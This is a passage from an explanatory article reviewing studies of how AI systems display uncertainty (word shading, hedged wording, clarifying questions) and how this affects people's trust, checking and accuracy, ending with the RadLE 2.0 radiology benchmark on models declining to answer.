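| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 4.09 | 61.7% |

Shading the words raised people's agreement with the AI from 67.4%, when they saw no uncertainty, to 73.0%. Agreement rose by about six points whether the AI was right or wrong. The AI was right half of the time, so the extra right answers and the extra mistakes cancelled out.

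Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that when only a few words are shaded red, people may be reassured about the rest of the answer, as if someone had checked it. Token probabilities don't justify that reassurance, because the words in a false statement can all have high probabilities, while a word can have a low probability simply because a synonym would have fitted equally well. Some participants said the shading told them where to look, while others found it distracting.

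The display of reasoning steps did not change agreement, but it reduced checking. People who saw it searched the web on 24.7% of questions, compared with 34.2% for people who saw no uncertainty, and they also clicked links in the answer less often. Villavicencio and colleagues see a risk that people treat such a display as a substitute for independent checking.

The study's figures make the result look less worrying. People who saw the reasoning steps searched on 33.9% of the questions the AI got wrong, about as often as the comparison group searched overall, but on only 15.7% of those it got right. They may therefore have skipped mainly searches they did not need. They also accepted wrong answers no more often than the comparison group did.

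None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. One reason may be that the scores were poor, because the researchers deliberately left the model's typical overconfidence in place. Another may be that checking did not always help; one participant who reported searching carefully and feeling very confident still got half the questions wrong.

The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of the level of detail, because each version used a different method to estimate uncertainty and a different kind of display. The red shading might have raised agreement for reasons other than its word-level detail. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this choice as realistic because each level needs its own method in practice. Testing the level alone would require using the same kind of estimate and display at all three levels.

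### Saying "I'm not sure"

A system can also express uncertainty in the text of its answer. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 404 people and a similar set of eight medical questions. The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and again half of them were right. In two of the groups, four of the eight answers opened with an expression of uncertainty, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems").

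| Group | Same answer as the AI | Accuracy | Based answer on own web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 92.9% |
| AI without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% | 19.1% |
| AI with impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% | 23.2% |
| AI with first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% | 27.0% |

Doubt expressed in the first person lowered agreement with the AI and raised accuracy by nearly nine points. The gain came from people accepting fewer wrong answers, according to an exploratory analysis. Impersonal wording had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. The two wordings did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy, so these results do not establish that the first person works better.

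The gain only made up for the accuracy people had lost by using the AI. People without any AI were right 74.2% of the time and took 1.6 minutes per question, compared with 2.1 minutes with the AI. Almost all of them searched the web, while most people with the AI did not.

The doubt also did not indicate which answers were wrong, because Kim and colleagues added it to answers at random. In the first-person group, accuracy was 75.7% on answers with doubt and 73.6% on those without, both about ten points higher than in the group that never saw any doubt (the comparison is approximate because the figures come from different statistical models). An occasional "I'm not sure" seems to have made people more careful with every answer. This helps when the AI is wrong half the time but, as with the warnings in the shared puzzle, it would help less with a more accurate AI.

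People in the first-person group were also less inclined to use the system again, rating this at 2.9 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.3 among people who saw no expression of doubt. As in the shared puzzle, the version that led to better decisions was less popular. Yet people often trust these systems too readily. Villavicencio and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Steyvers and colleagues, *What large language models know and what people think they know*, as part of the evidence for this misplaced trust.

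### Asking a question instead

Sometimes the answers vary because the question is unclear. If someone asks where parliament met in 1920 without naming a country, the sampled answers might include Melbourne, London and Ottawa, each correct for a different country. The semantic entropy would be high, but the system should ask which country the person means instead of warning that the answer may be unreliable.

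*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that clarifying questions have a side effect. In the study, 180 people used an AI assistant for three everyday decisions, such as buying a lock or renting an apartment. Each task had three fixed requirements. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences and followed the answers. Two of each person's three recommendations broke one of the requirements. For example, the assistant might ask whether the person wanted to install a lock themselves, then recommend one that suited their answer but would take two weeks to arrive, although the task required installation within one week.

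| | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted unchanged, no requirement broken | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted unchanged, one requirement broken | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions spent less time reading the recommendations and accepted more of them. Acceptance rose by about the same amount for good and faulty recommendations, so people became no worse at telling them apart. They were also more satisfied and felt that the assistant had understood them better.

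Some of the extra acceptance was justified. Without questions, the assistant chose between preferences at random, so people had more reason to ask for changes even when a recommendation met every requirement. But this does not justify accepting a recommendation that failed a requirement, such as a lock that would arrive too late. People who had answered questions accepted 60% of recommendations with a mistake in a part the questions had covered, compared with 43% when the mistake was in the part the assistant had not asked about.

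The assistant in this experiment always asked a question, regardless of its uncertainty, and it asked about preferences, not facts. A system that asked only when its semantic entropy was high would ask less often. But the entropy would normally fall after the person replied, and Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that the person would then become less attentive. Chakrabarti's results suggest that such a system could also fail to ask when it has accepted a false premise, because its entropy can then be low.

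### Radiology models that may decline to answer

When neither the model nor the user can resolve the doubt, the useful response is to pass the question to an expert. RadLE 2.0 (Radiology's Last Exam) tests whether general-purpose and medical AI models do this when they read difficult scans. The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India published the results in July 2026. For each of 200 cases, a model had to either name a diagnosis and rate its confidence from 0 to 4, or answer "I don't know".

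According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a panel of radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 points on the main index, and the best of 16 models scored 758. Confident right answers earned the most points, confident wrong ones lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero. Several models would have scored much better by declining more often. Models with downloadable weights and models trained for medicine were worst at this. They tried to answer almost every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence.

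A different model led each of the three rankings. Claude Fable 5 led the main index, Gemini 3 Pro gave the most correct diagnoses, and Muse Spark 1.1, a model from Meta, led an index of how well a model hands cases over. That index combines how reliable a model's own answers are, how many cases it settles itself and how well it passes uncertain cases to a specialist. The most accurate model was therefore not the best at identifying which cases to leave to a radiologist.

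Accuracy has improved quickly. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Gemini 3.0 Pro correctly diagnosed 51% of the cases in the first version of the test, compared with 45% for trainees and 83% for qualified radiologists. Progress on reducing guessing has been less consistent. The Decoder reports that Meta nearly halved Muse Spark 1.1's rate of false answers, mainly because the model declines to answer more often. Grok 4.5, by contrast, gives significantly more false answers than its predecessor, although its factual knowledge has also increased.

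Suvrankar Datta, who leads the RadLE project, told the medical outlet ReachMD that patients photograph their scans at home and ask a chatbot for a diagnosis. Nobody is there to take over the uncertain cases. A confident wrong answer could persuade a patient with a serious condition not to see a doctor.

RadLE scored models and radiologists separately, so it does not show how well they would do together. No radiologist received the cases that a model had declined. Those cases may be hard for people too, as with the Serengeti photographs.

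The main index is also a limited test of confidence. Datta described the score as the confidence rating, counted as positive for a right answer and negative for a wrong one. If gains and losses match at every confidence level, a model scores best on average by reporting full confidence whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose full confidence is worth 10 points, half confidence is worth 5, and the chance of being right is 60%. Full confidence then earns 2 points on average, half confidence earns 1 and declining earns none. The index therefore does not reward a model for distinguishing a 60% chance of being right from a 95% chance.

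A hospital would need that distinction because it would rarely want a model to answer with only a 60% chance of being right. If a wrong diagnosis does ten times as much harm as a right one does good, and handing the case over does neither, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 10/11, or about 91%.
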